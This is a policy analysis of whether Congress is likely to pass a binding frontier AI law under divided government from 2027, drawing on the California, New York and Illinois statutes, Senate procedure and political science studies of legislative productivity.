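# Divided government and the odds of a binding federal law on frontier AI

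## What a binding federal law on frontier AI would be, and what it takes to pass one

A binding federal law on frontier AI would be an act of the United States Congress that imposes duties on the companies building the most capable AI models and penalizes violations. No such act exists. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and their rivals are subject to general law (fraud, contract, product liability) and new statutes in a few states, and they have made voluntary commitments to the government. In November 2026 voters gave the Democratic Party both chambers of Congress, while Donald Trump, a Republican, remains president until January 2029. Any frontier AI bill that becomes law before then needs Trump's consent or enough Republican votes in Congress to override his veto.

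### Which models, which companies, which harms

A frontier model is an AI model among the most capable of its time. That definition is hard for a court to apply, so legislators use the amount of computation used in training as a proxy. California's SB 53, the first of the state laws, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to the text in AGORA, a public archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Later fine-tuning counts toward the total. Most of the law's duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

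Computation is an imperfect stand-in for capability. As chips get cheaper, a fixed line takes in more and more models, including some well behind the leaders, while a small but dangerous model can sit below it. California's legislators conceded the second point in the act's own findings, and they told a state agency to recommend each year whether the definitions need changing. The European Union has lower thresholds and lets officials designate smaller models directly, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) explains. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute.)

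SB 53 is about disasters and leaves bias, copyright and jobs to other laws. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in one incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

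### Three strengths of law

In this report, a statute is binding if it places duties on frontier developers and lets someone enforce them through penalties, orders or court action. The three types of binding statute, from weakest to strongest, are reporting laws, testing laws and approval laws.

SB 53 is a reporting law. A large developer has to write, publish and follow a safety framework, which explains how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. By the time it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how far outsiders took part in them. If a developer loses control of a model and someone gets hurt, it has 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate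 authority if lives are in imminent danger. Lying about any of this is also a violation. But the developer chooses its own risk thresholds, and nobody outside the company has to examine the model before release.

Laws of this type carry modest fines. Illinois allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the state attorney general can sue, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a comparison of the state acts by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Publicity probably does more than the fines to make developers comply.

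A testing law adds mandatory tests of the model by a government laboratory or an independent evaluator. According to CSIS, New York's bill began with a third-party evaluation requirement, which legislators removed after fierce opposition, and California's bill gained one in July 2025 but no longer had it at final passage. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. CSIS groups this with mandatory third-party evaluation, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe a narrower role in which the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act and whether its internal controls work. An auditor could do this without testing the model, so the Illinois act belongs among the stronger reporting laws.

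An approval law would let the government block a model. Officials would have to approve it before release, or perhaps before training, much as the Food and Drug Administration must approve a new drug before it goes on sale. The idea has had some unlikely supporters. OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS, and in the spring of 2026 Trump's own economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, spoke of releasing models only "after they've been proven safe". But the order that came out in June was voluntary, and none of the state laws lets officials withhold a model.

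Each strength of law includes the one below it, so an approval law can't be more likely than a law that at least requires tests, which can't be more likely than a binding statute of any kind. The states' experience suggests that the gaps in likelihood are wide. CSIS found that the strictest state proposals failed, and that the bills that became law mostly codified what the leading companies already did. The analysis covers only a handful of cases, in legislatures whose rules differ from those of Congress, and stops in June 2026. But it is the most direct evidence available on how much harder it is to pass each stronger kind of law.

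### The state laws

California, New York and Illinois have frontier AI laws, but Congress has passed none. California's took effect on January 1, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That act and the Illinois act, signed in July, both take effect on January 1, 2027, though the main duties in the Illinois act don't apply until 2028. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published in late October, covers the same three states.

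Davis Wright Tremaine reads the definitions in the three laws as nearly identical. Levi and colleagues attribute a higher casualty threshold and a separate cost test to New York, but both appear to come from the text before the March amendment. All three laws let a developer meet at least some of its duties by following an equivalent federal standard, if one exists. Illinois would accept such a standard only if it required audits as rigorous as its own.

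### What does not count

Several things that people loosely call federal AI regulation fall outside this definition. An executive order does not qualify because the president issues it alone and a successor can cancel it the same way. The June 2026 order set up a voluntary process for companies to give the government early access to their models. Voluntary agreements do not qualify either. Five companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI) have agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing office, evaluate their models before release, but no statute requires them to sign such an agreement or penalizes them for leaving it.

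Export controls on chips are strict, but they bind the seller of the hardware. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has required licenses to ship the most advanced AI chips to China, but this rule does not govern how carefully an American company trains its models. A later use of export controls is harder to classify. On June 12, 2026, the government used an export-control directive to cut off non-U.S. citizens from Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models. The directive was compulsory and aimed at frontier models, but it was an executive action about who may use a model, and Congress did not vote on it.

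In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that meet a standard of ideological neutrality, but federal purchasing rules like this one bind only developers that want federal contracts. The Take It Down Act, which Congress passed and Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made fakes, and requires platforms to remove them. Its duties fall on the people who post the images and the sites that host them, so it does not count as a binding law on frontier AI, and a ban on companion chatbots for children would not count either.

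The vehicle makes no difference. A few pages of frontier AI duties inside a thousand-page defense bill would count in full.

### From bill to law

In the United States, government is unified when one party holds the presidency, the House of Representatives and the Senate, and divided when the president's party lacks a majority in at least one chamber. Republicans have had unified government since January 2025. It ends when the 120th Congress meets in January 2027.

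An AI bill goes first to committee, usually Commerce, Science, and Transportation in the Senate or Energy and Commerce in the House, though the judiciary and oversight committees also handle parts of the subject. The chair decides which bills get a hearing and which get a markup, the session where members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full chamber. A bill the chair dislikes usually goes no further. Bracy (2026) points out in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* that from January the chairs will be Democrats, with subpoena power. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, who is in line to lead Energy and Commerce, has said he wants to "rein in Big Tech".

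A bill needs only a simple majority on the House floor, and the majority party largely controls what comes up for a vote. Senate rules let senators prolong debate indefinitely to prevent a vote, a tactic known as the filibuster. The Senate can end one through a motion called cloture. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate*, sixteen senators file the motion, the Senate normally votes on it on the second day of session afterwards, and it passes with three-fifths of all senators, normally 60. Opponents can usually filibuster twice, once on the motion to take up the bill and again on the bill itself, so even a bill with 60 firm supporters can use up a good deal of floor time. The threshold comes from the Senate's own rules. Brookings' *What is the Senate filibuster* recounts that senators created cloture in 1917 with a two-thirds requirement and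 lowered it to three-fifths in 1975.

Once debate ends, a simple majority passes the bill. The House and Senate must then agree on identical text, which can mean another round of votes. The president can sign or veto the bill. If the president does neither within ten days, not counting Sundays, the bill becomes law as long as Congress is still in session. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. A bill that has not completed this process when the two-year Congress ends expires, and its sponsors have to start over.

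### The votes after November 2026

Democrats will have 56 senators in the new Congress, counting the two independents who caucus with them. Alaska's race was the last to be settled, on November 17. It was the party's ninth gain, after others in Republican territory such as Texas, Kansas and Mississippi (Altimari and Lesniewski, 2026, *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska*).

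A recount in Minnesota gave Democrats their 260th House seat on December 3, against 173 for Republicans (Commander, 2026, *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*). The other two seats, both in Louisiana, go to runoffs on December 12 (ABC News, 2026, *Democrat Jake Johnson wins Minnesota US House district following recount*).

The rest is subtraction. The table assumes that every member votes and that every Democrat votes yes.

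| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| House passage | 218 | 260 | 0 |
| Senate cloture | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Senate passage | 51 | 56 | 0 |
| Senate override | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| House override | 290 | 260 | 30 |

The number of House Republicans needed for an override drops to 29 if Democrats win one of the Louisiana runoffs, and to 28 if they win both. *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?* (Stevenson, 2026) gives 31, based on an earlier projection of 259 Democratic seats. Cloture requires one in eleven Republican senators. An override requires one in four, plus about one in six House Republicans, so the Senate is the harder chamber for an override too.

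Absences affect the two Senate thresholds differently. Cloture requires three-fifths of all senators, so a Republican's absence has the same effect as a no vote. An override requires two-thirds of those voting, so every three absences reduce the number of votes needed by two. A Republican who does not want to defy the president publicly can therefore help an override by missing the vote.

It is optimistic to assume that every Democrat votes yes. On a simple-majority vote the party can lose five senators and still win, but at cloture or on an override, each Democrat who defects must be replaced by another Republican. Several of the new senators come from states that usually vote Republican. Democrats also disagree about AI. Bracy contrasts Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who want to curb the development of superintelligence, with Representative Scott Peters, a moderate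 who called the discussion so far "pretty devoid of fact".

Unified government would not solve the sixty-vote problem. In 2009, Democrats held the White House but still needed all 60 members of their Senate coalition to advance the Affordable Care Act. Bill Clinton's earlier health plan never reached a final vote, although Democrats controlled Congress at the time.

Winning eleven Republican senators may also be not much harder than winning four. Sarah Binder, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies the filibuster, told Stevenson that so few senators now sit near the center that a bill with enough concessions to win four Republicans might win a dozen or more. That would be enough for the Senate's half of an override. But this is a hunch about bills in general, and Binder's colleague Casey Burgat told Stevenson there was not "a lot of room for bipartisan legislating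 right now". The concessions needed to win the fourth Republican are also likely to weaken the bill's duties on developers.

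## How many major laws Congress passes under divided and unified government

Since the Second World War, Congress has passed major laws under divided government much more often than many political scientists expected, though how much more often depends on what one counts. *Polarized We Govern?* (Binder 2014) reports that the United States had divided government only 14 percent of the time from 1897 to 1954, then two-thirds of the time from 1955 to 1990. Many political scientists of the later period thought it would paralyze Congress. V. O. Key, a leading scholar of American parties, wrote in 1964 that unified control did not assure energetic government but that divided control "precludes it". If he were right, a frontier AI bill would have almost no chance before 2029.

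### Mayhew's list of important laws

David Mayhew, a political scientist at Yale, put the old view to its first systematic test in *Divided We Govern* (1991). He counted the important laws, meaning innovative and consequential ones, that each two-year Congress passed, starting in 1947. He searched for them in two sweeps and counted any law that turned up in either. The first sweep used judgments from the time, especially the reviews of the congressional year in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*. The second used books and articles by policy specialists to identify laws they thought had mattered in retrospect. Mayhew included treaties and constitutional amendments but left out defense policy, routine spending acts and short extensions of existing laws.

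*The Legislative Impact of Divided Government* (Edwards, Barrett and Peake, 1997) reprints David Mayhew's count of important laws for each Congress, from which the averages here are calculated. From 1947 to 1990, nine Congresses under unified government passed 115 important laws, or 12.8 each, and thirteen under divided government passed 152, or 11.7 each. The gap of about one law per Congress is small next to the variation within each kind of government. Congresses passed between 6 and 22 important laws under unified government, and between 5 and 22 under divided government.

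The averages are close in large part because Congress passed so many important laws under Richard Nixon and Gerald Ford. Democratic Congresses produced 74 in the two Republicans' eight years, or 18.5 per Congress. The average was 16.5 under Kennedy and Johnson, when Democrats controlled both Congress and the presidency. Mayhew attributed the high output in both periods to a public mood that favored government action from 1961 to 1976. Without those sixteen years, the averages drop to 9.8 under unified government and 8.7 under divided government, still a gap of only about one law. Mayhew also gave weight to the timing of presidential terms and to issues that cut across the usual left–right divide.

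Nearly all the divided governments in this record had a Republican president and Democrats in control of at least one chamber. The only exception before the 1990s was in 1947–48, when Harry Truman, a Democrat, faced a Republican Congress. This pattern helps in forecasting 2027 and 2028, when the same pairing returns, although the parties have changed a great deal since Nixon.

Mayhew has kept adding to the list, at least through *List of important enactments, 2021-2022*. Specialists need years to assess a law, so the recent additions must rest mainly on judgments made around the time the laws passed. He has also qualified his conclusion. In a 2011 book he tracked presidents' main proposals over sixty years and found, as Binder reports, that they did better under unified government. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, since a president's program is only part of what Congress passes.

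### Disputes over what belongs on the list

Sean Kelly argued in 1993 that a law found in only one of the two sweeps might not be a landmark. When he counted only the laws found in both, unified government did outperform divided government. But his rule works only for laws old enough for historians to have assessed, and it excludes any law whose importance people did not recognize when it passed.

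Howell, Adler and colleagues (2000), in *Divided Government and the Legislative Productivity of Congress, 1945-94*, corrected for long-run drift in the average of Mayhew's combined list of laws, which can be mistaken for an effect of party control or hide a real one. They then found that Congress passed about 30 percent fewer laws recognized as landmarks at the time under divided government, but more laws that only later specialists recognized. Combining the two groups, as Mayhew did, shows almost no difference.

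Howell and colleagues think the first group is the better guide to the politics of Congress. The second group has some value too, because year-end reviews tend to focus on the big fights, and a technical law that both parties accepted with little dispute may look important only a decade later. A modest reporting law for AI developers could be that kind of law.

They then sorted all 17,663 public laws of 1945 to 1994 into four classes of significance. The fall of about 30 percent under divided government appeared only in the top class. Divided government made no substantive difference to the number of laws that were important but short of landmark status, and Congress passed more trivial laws under it. It therefore seems to hinder mainly the most ambitious legislation. If the same holds for AI, divided government would reduce the odds of an approval law more than those of a reporting law.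 This inference rests on one classification of laws, none of them about AI, but it fits the states' experience that the strictest bills fail first.

Stephen Ansolabehere, Maxwell Palmer and Benjamin Schneer extended the count of significant acts back to the first Congress in 1789. In *Are Divided Governments the Cause of Delays and Shutdowns?* (2019), a podcast from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, Schneer said that Congresses under divided government have passed about three fewer significant acts each, but that party control explains little of the overall rise and fall in lawmaking. The data cover far more than the couple of dozen Congresses usually studied, but they include the nineteenth century, when the federal government regulated very little, so the long-run average is a loose guide to a technology bill in 2027.

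### Counting the bills that failed

Mayhew's list counts only laws that passed, so a Congress that passes twelve of twenty serious proposals looks the same on it as one that passes twelve of sixty. Edwards and colleagues counted the failures. They began with more than 2,000 failed bills from Congressional Quarterly's yearly almanacs for 1947 to 1992. They kept potentially important bills on which the president had taken a position, provided that a committee or subcommittee had held hearings on the bill or that a real policy dispute had prevented a hearing. That left 519 failures, compared with Mayhew's 274 successes for the same years.

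Of these 519 bills, 250 passed neither chamber and 173 passed only one. The other 96 passed both but fell to a veto or to a disagreement over the final text. Bills were no more likely to die in the Senate than in the House, although senators filibustered much less then than they do now.

The table adds up the counts that Edwards and colleagues give for each Congress. "Bills considered" means the failures plus the important laws.

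| 1947–92 | Unified government | Divided government |
|---|---|---|
| Congresses | 9 | 14 |
| Bills considered per Congress | 31.2 | 36.6 |
| Important laws per Congress | 12.8 | 11.4 |
| Share of bills that became law | 41% | 31% |
| Share of bills the president opposed | 12% | 38% |
| Bills passed with the president's support | 113 of 248 | 149 of 316 |
| Bills passed over the president's opposition | 2 of 33 | 10 of 196 |

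(The paper's own text has 37 percent where the counts give 38.)

A serious bill was about ten percentage points less likely to become law under divided government. The last three rows show that the difference comes from how often the president opposed bills. An opposition Congress takes up more bills that the president dislikes. Under either kind of control, bills the president supported passed a little under half the time, and bills the president opposed almost always failed. If presidents under divided government had opposed only 12 percent of bills, and the success rates had stayed the same, about 42 percent of bills would have passed, slightly more than under unified government.

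Party control therefore affects a particular bill mainly through the president's attitude to it. A Democratic AI bill that Trump was willing to sign would belong with the 316, and one he rejected would belong with the 196.

But the two groups aren't as far apart as they look, because Edwards and colleagues counted a president as supporting any important law that the president had signed. If the White House fights a bill for a year, wins some concessions and gives in, the bill counts as a success with presidential support. An opposed bill can count as a success only if Congress overrides a veto, which partly explains the low success rate of opposed bills. The numbers reflect presidents' final positions fairly well but are a poor guide to what happens after a president first objects. This matters here because Trump's tone on AI regulation changed more than once in the autumn of 2026.

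Edwards and colleagues also used a regression to separate the effect of party control from other influences. They estimated 1.7 failures for every important law passed under unified government and 2.47 under divided government, equivalent to chances of passage of 37 percent and 29 percent. These estimates assume a balanced budget and exclude the two years after a president's first election. In those two years there were 0.65 fewer failures per law, a difference nearly as large as the effect of party control (0.77). This raises the chances to about 49 percent under unified government and 35 percent under divided government.

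So Congress passed almost as many major laws under a new president with divided government as it did later in a presidency with unified government. Trump is in his last term, so 2027 and 2028 won't have the increase that comes with a new president. The Congress that meets in January 2029 may have one, even if government is divided again.

Divided government added 6.7 failed bills per Congress that the president opposed. Edwards and colleagues go too far in treating these as laws that unified government would probably have passed. Many of the bills existed only because the opposition party ran the committees. If Republicans had controlled Congress under Nixon, they would not have sent him most of the Democratic bills he blocked, so those bills would not have become law under unified Republican government either.

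### Binder's gridlock score

Binder used salient issues instead of bills as her denominator, first in her book *Stalemate* (2003), which covered 1947 to 2000, and then in the 2014 update. She counted an issue as salient if the *New York Times* ran at least four unsigned editorials about it during one Congress. Her gridlock score is the percentage of salient issues on which Congress and the president had not acted by the end of that Congress.

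The score averaged about 40 percent under unified government. It reached 71 percent under divided government in 2011–12, after Republicans took the House from Barack Obama's party. That was about the same as in the last two years of Bill Clinton's presidency, when government was also divided. In 2009–10, when Democrats controlled both chambers and the presidency, the score was nearly thirty points lower than in 2011–12.

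Party control looks less decisive across the whole series than in those two Congresses. In the earlier data, Binder found significantly more gridlock under divided government. When she added the years to 2012, the estimated effect was still toward more gridlock but narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07 on a one-tailed test, against the conventional 0.05). Much of this is due to the 2003–04 Congress, when 60 percent of salient issues went unresolved even though Republicans held the presidency and both chambers. The effect becomes significant again if Binder leaves that Congress out. Because its significance depends on one observation out of 33, the result isn't strong evidence for or against an effect of divided government.

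The evidence was stronger for two other influences. Gridlock rose when the parties were more polarized, meaning further apart ideologically with fewer members in between, and when the House and Senate disagreed with each other, whether or not the same party ran both. The second finding is mildly encouraging for 2027 because Democrats will hold both chambers, though sharing a party doesn't guarantee that the chambers will agree on AI.

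Binder admits that the score is generous to Congress. It counted a two-year highway bill as a success in 2012, even though such bills had traditionally lasted six years. It also counted the 2011 deficit deal, which left much of the work to a special committee that then failed. By the same standard, Congress might get credit for addressing AI in 2027 if it passed a law that funded safety research but placed no binding duties on anyone.

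### How often majority parties get what they want

Curry and Lee (2020), in *Unified or divided government?*, examine whether the majority party in Congress enacted what it said it wanted, whereas most counts treat all important laws alike, whoever wanted them. The article presents the main results of their book *The Limits of Party*, which tracked 265 policy goals of congressional majorities from 1985 to 2018. They counted a goal as a success if the party enacted a law that achieved at least some of it.

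Majority parties failed completely on 43 percent of their goals under unified government and 49 percent under divided government. This six-point difference is much smaller than one would guess from the way the parties talk about unified control. Neither party did better than the other, and the rates showed no trend over the thirty-four years studied.

The filibuster explains part of unified government's disappointing record, and disagreement within the majority party explains the rest. Every party that held the presidency and both chambers in these years lost at least one of its top priorities because its own members could not agree. Democrats failed to enact their climate bill in 2009–10, for example, and Republicans failed to replace the Affordable Care Act in 2017. A Democratic sweep in 2028 would therefore not guarantee a federal AI law, because the party's members would still have to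 agree on one.

Curry and Lee also sorted the successes by how the majority achieved them. Only 19 of the 265 goals passed over strong opposition from the minority, and even under unified government such wins made up just 26 percent of successes. Under divided government, the majority most often succeeded by opening with a partisan proposal and then dropping its most controversial parts, which happened in 60 percent of successes. In 34 percent, it sought broad agreement from the start. (Some successes fall into more than one group.) A few others were trades in which each party got something it wanted, such as the 2007 deal that combined a higher minimum wage with tax breaks for small businesses.

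That habit of backing down makes the 51 percent much less relevant to a binding AI law than it first appears. If Democrats propose mandatory testing but settle for published safety plans, they have still passed a reporting law. If they settle for voluntary standards, Curry and Lee's method could count a success even though developers had no new duties. The goals they studied were also the priorities of a party's leaders, and Democratic leaders have to weigh AI against health care, prices and their other promises to voters.

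About 90 percent of the bills that became law passed the House with majorities of both parties in favor, and in the Senate more than half of the minority party typically voted yes. Of the major laws on Mayhew's list since 2010, 90 percent had the support of most minority-party members in at least one chamber.

With Republicans down to 44 senators, more than half of them would be at least 23, which together with the Democrats makes 79 votes, more than enough for cloture or an override. A veteran Republican aide told Curry and Lee that it was hard to tell an offer that would win eight Democrats from one that would win thirty, because members "tend to go in groups". Binder's guess that a bill with four Republican senators might attract a dozen follows the same reasoning. However, these figures cover only bills that passed, and leave out those that failed because the first few members of the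 minority never came on board. The minority party in 2027 will also be the president's own, so its members will have more reason than usual to wait for a signal from the White House.

### Whether polarization has widened the gap

Much of the evidence so far comes from a less polarized Congress. If divided government hinders major legislation more now that the parties are further apart, the older averages overestimate how many major laws Congress is likely to pass in 2027.

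The record of the 2023–24 Congress supports pessimism about lawmaking under divided government. Democrats held the presidency and the Senate while Republicans held the House. Marc Jacob, Barton Lee and Gabriele Gratton noted in ProMarket that Congress passed just 34 laws in the first year. The political scientist Craig Volden told Reuters that earlier periods of divided government had not been this unproductive. But Republicans had a House majority of only five seats, and a small faction repeatedly blocked the party's own bills. House Democrats will have a far larger majority in 2027. The total number of laws is also a weak measure of major lawmaking, because most laws are minor and, as Howell and colleagues showed, the number of trivial laws doesn't rise and fall with the number of landmark laws.

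The kind of division may also matter. Bianco and Smyth (2020), in *The Bicameral Roots of Congressional Deadlock*, distinguish Congresses in which each party holds one chamber from those in which one party holds both and faces a president of the other. They argue that polarization reduces the output of laws only under a particular pattern of division, and their title suggests that the pattern involves conflict between the chambers. Control of the chambers was split in 2011–12 and 2023–24, which are often cited as examples of gridlock, but will not be in 2027–28.

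Jones (2001), in *Party Polarization and Legislative Gridlock*, examined major proposals from 1975 to 1998 and found that divided government had no effect of its own once he accounted for polarization and how many seats each party held. If he is right, knowing whether Democrats have 51 or 56 senators would help a forecaster more than knowing whether government is divided. Edwards and colleagues tried measures based on the size of the opposition in Congress, but these didn't change their results much. Neither study covers the past quarter-century, in which a 60-vote requirement has become routine for almost everything in the Senate.

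Others question whether fewer laws mean less policy. In *Legislative Capacity & Administrative Power Under Divided Polarization* (2021), Farhang examined the content of statutes and found that Congress had enacted a growing volume of significant regulatory policy in the polarized era, but in fewer laws. If so, a count of laws exaggerates the decline, and Congress may now be more likely to regulate an unfamiliar subject as part of a large package than in a separate law. Clare Brock of Colorado State University and colleagues compared polarization in the House with changes in budgets and public laws. They found that higher polarization went with longer periods of inaction and more extreme bursts of change, according to Penn State's *Political polarization may slow legislation, make higher-stakes laws likelier*. This is a correlation, and Jacob, Lee and Gratton argue that gridlock also makes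 Congress more polarized.

Polarization has probably made major laws harder to pass under both kinds of government. There is little evidence that it has made divided government less productive relative to unified government. Curry and Lee found no trend through 2018, and the difference between divided and unified government shrank in Binder's longer series. Unified government has lost much of its old advantage because the Senate minority now filibusters so readily.

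### From a count of laws to the chance of one bill

The 30 percent figure from Howell and colleagues is the fall in the number of landmark laws under divided government, so it can't be subtracted from a single bill's chance of passing. For example, it doesn't imply that a bill with a 40 percent chance under unified government would have a 10 percent chance under divided government.

If Congress seriously considers 40 ambitious bills under unified government and passes 12, the average bill has a 30 percent chance of passing. If the number of laws then falls by 30 percent, to 8.4, and the same 40 bills are on the agenda, the average chance falls to 21 percent. That is a drop of nine percentage points, whereas a drop of 30 points would mean that no bills passed.

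The drop in percentage points also depends on the bill's chance under unified government. The same proportional cut would lower a 10 percent chance to 7 percent. For an ambitious bill on a new subject, divided government may therefore lower the odds by only a few points, because the bill was unlikely to pass anyway.

All this assumes that the agenda stays the same size, which it may not. If A is the number of serious bills and p is the average chance that one passes, the expected number of laws is

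N = A × p

and the number under divided government compared with unified government is

N(divided) / N(unified) = [A(divided) / A(unified)] × [p(divided) / p(unified)].

In the counts from Edwards and colleagues, Congress passed 11 percent fewer important laws under divided government but considered 17 percent more bills. The average bill's chance of passing therefore fell by 24 percent (0.89 / 1.17 = 0.76). Mayhew's list shows only the 11 percent drop, so it can hide much of the fall in a bill's chances when an opposition Congress considers more bills.

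Legislators may also propose less contentious bills under divided government. *Governing through Gridlock* found this pattern by comparing bills introduced in state legislatures over 117 years. If members of Congress do the same, the bills they introduce in 2027 will be milder than the ones they would have written for a sympathetic president, and the success rate will overstate the odds of passing a strict AI law.

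The studies can still give a rough range for how much divided government lowers a bill's chance of passing. Curry and Lee's success rates fall from 57 to 51 percent, which is equivalent to multiplying a bill's chance by 0.89. The regression by Edwards and colleagues gives a multiplier of 0.78. Howell and colleagues' result gives 0.70 if the agenda stays the same size, and about 0.60 if it grows by the 17 percent in the counts above. A bill with a 20 percent chance under unified government would therefore have a 12 to 18 percent chance under divided government. The studies measure different things over different years, so this is a range of plausible values with no formal margin of error. It is also an average over bills that presidents supported and bills that they opposed.

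### A single bill on a new subject

A multiplier for divided government has to be applied to a base rate, and none of these studies gives the chance that Congress will regulate a technology it has never regulated before. Most of the bills in the Edwards count had already reached a hearing, and the goals Curry and Lee tracked had the backing of party leaders. Their success rates of 30 to 60 percent would be far too high for a newly introduced AI bill, which would first have to get a hearing or win that backing.

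Public attention might help a binding AI law pass. Binder found that Congress left unresolved about 54 percent of the issues the *Times* had mentioned in a single editorial, compared with about 43 percent of those mentioned in five or more. The ranges of uncertainty overlap, and editors may write more about issues Congress is already acting on, so this is only modest evidence that attention helps.

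Crises have had a much larger effect. Eight of the 35 salient issues in the Congress of 2001–02 arose directly from the attacks of September 11, 2001, and Congress and the president acted on all eight. They deadlocked on just under half of the rest. Government was divided for most of that period. It was also divided in 2008, when Congress rescued the banks after Lehman Brothers collapsed, and in 2020, when it passed $2.2 trillion in pandemic relief. A serious AI accident could change the odds in the same way, and much faster than ordinary lobbying. But in all three emergencies the president also wanted a law, and a law passed quickly may not address the underlying problem. Congress rescued the banks in 2008 but did not overhaul financial regulation until 2010, under unified government.

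The form of the bill also matters. Mayhew listed whole laws and excluded defense policy, so AI duties inside the annual defense authorization might never have been counted. A modest provision might also fall among the important but lesser laws, for which Howell and colleagues found no reduction under divided government. A free-standing approval law would almost certainly be a landmark, so the full 30 percent reduction is the more reasonable starting assumption.

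The averages also come from a small number of Congresses, few of which resemble the one that will meet in January. Trump's position could easily matter more than the difference between a multiplier of 0.6 and one of 0.9. If he decides to sign an AI bill, divided government would lower its odds only slightly. But a multiplier of 0.7 would be much too high if he is determined to veto it, because Congress would then have to override him, which has succeeded in only 10 of 196 attempts.

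## What Congress did with earlier technologies and hazardous industries

Earlier attempts to regulate powerful industries can give a rough base rate for a frontier AI law. Federal safety laws for whole industries since 1970 and bills on digital technology since about 2016 are two useful sets of similar past cases, which forecasters call reference classes.

### Which cases count

Both classes are limited to bills that would have placed new, enforceable duties on private companies to protect other people or the country. The safety class contains only famous laws, so every bill in it passed. The digital class also includes prominent bills that failed, if a committee in either chamber approved some version.

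The table counts time from the first bill that contained the law's central duty, and identifying that bill is often a judgment call. "Congresses" means the number of two-year Congresses that had a version of the bill before them, including the one that passed it. This number excludes any Congress that had less than six months left when the first version appeared.

| Case | Government | House vote | Senate vote | Years | Congresses | President's first position |
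|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety laws** | | | | | | |
| Clean Air Act amendments, 1970 | Divided | 374–1 | 73–0 | 4 | 2 | Offered a milder bill |
| Occupational Safety and Health Act, 1970 | Divided | 384–5 | 83–3 | 3 | 2 | Offered a weaker bill |
| Clean Air Act amendments, 1990 | Divided | 401–25 | 89–10 | 9 | 5 | Reagan opposed, Bush offered a bill |
| Sarbanes-Oxley (corporate accounting), 2002 | Divided | 423–3 | 99–0 | Under 1 | 1 | Preferred a weaker bill |
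| Dodd-Frank (banking), 2010 | Unified | 237–192 | 60–39 | 1 | 1 | Proposed it |
| Chemical safety law, 2016 | Divided | 403–12 | Voice vote | 11 | 6 | Obama supported reform |
| **Digital laws** | | | | | | |
| FOSTA (sex trafficking online), 2018 | Unified | 388–25 | 97–2 | 1 | 1 | Supported |
| TikTok divestiture law, 2024 | Divided | 360–58 | 79–18 | 1 | 1 | Supported |
| Take It Down Act, 2025 | Unified | 409–2 | Unanimous consent | 1 | 2 | Supported |
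| GENIUS Act (stablecoins), 2025 | Unified | 308–122 | 68–30 | 5 | 3 | Supported |
| **Digital failures** | | | | | | |
| Comprehensive privacy bills, since 2018 | Both kinds | None | None | 8 so far | 5 | Biden supported |
| Kids Online Safety Act, since 2022 | Both kinds | 267–117 (2026) | 91–3 (2024) | 4 so far | 3 | Biden supported |
| Antitrust bill for large platforms, from 2021 | Both kinds | None | None | – | 2 | Biden supported |

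In 1970, each chamber voted on its own version. The TikTok votes were on the foreign aid package that included the measure. The House had already passed the measure alone, 352–65. The two votes on children's safety were taken two years apart, on different texts.

Five of the six safety laws passed under divided government, and Congress did not have to override a veto to pass any of the five. Presidents who resisted at first usually had an alternative bill of their own, which gave Congress something to bargain over. Congress does not have that when a president wants no law at all.

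### The job safety law of 1970

The Occupational Safety and Health Act is the nearest parallel to 2027, with a Republican president, a Democratic Congress and an industry that at first opposed any such law. MacLaury's *The Job Safety Law of 1970* traces the act to January 1968, when Lyndon Johnson asked Congress to let the Labor Department set and enforce safety standards covering 50 million workers. More than 14,000 workers were dying on the job each year at the time. Johnson's bill would have let inspectors enter workplaces without notice and subjected violators to fines or jail. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce led the campaign against the bill, which never came to a vote even though Democrats held the presidency and both chambers of Congress.

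Richard Nixon offered a weaker version in August 1969. A five-person board would set the standards, the law would punish only willful and flagrant violations, and small employers would be exempt. The Chamber switched sides and backed Nixon's bill because it preferred the board to the Labor Department and because business leaders had come to think that some law was inevitable. The unions, which had supported Johnson's bill, opposed Nixon's.

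Congress settled the matter after the November 1970 election. Senate Republicans came within two votes of replacing the Democratic bill with Nixon's. Jacob Javits, a New York Republican, then proposed that the Labor Department set the standards and a separate commission hear appeals from its decisions, and the White House accepted. The House voted for a version closer to Nixon's, but Democratic committee chairs chose the negotiators, who adopted the Senate bill almost unchanged. When the administration announced that Nixon approved, Republican opponents in the House dropped their plans to fight it.

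Nixon's weaker bill helped a stronger one pass. Once the White House and the Chamber had endorsed a federal law, they could no longer argue against having one, and the dispute shifted to who would run it. A modest White House bill on frontier AI might have the same effect, although Republicans in 1970 were far more willing to cross party lines than they are now.

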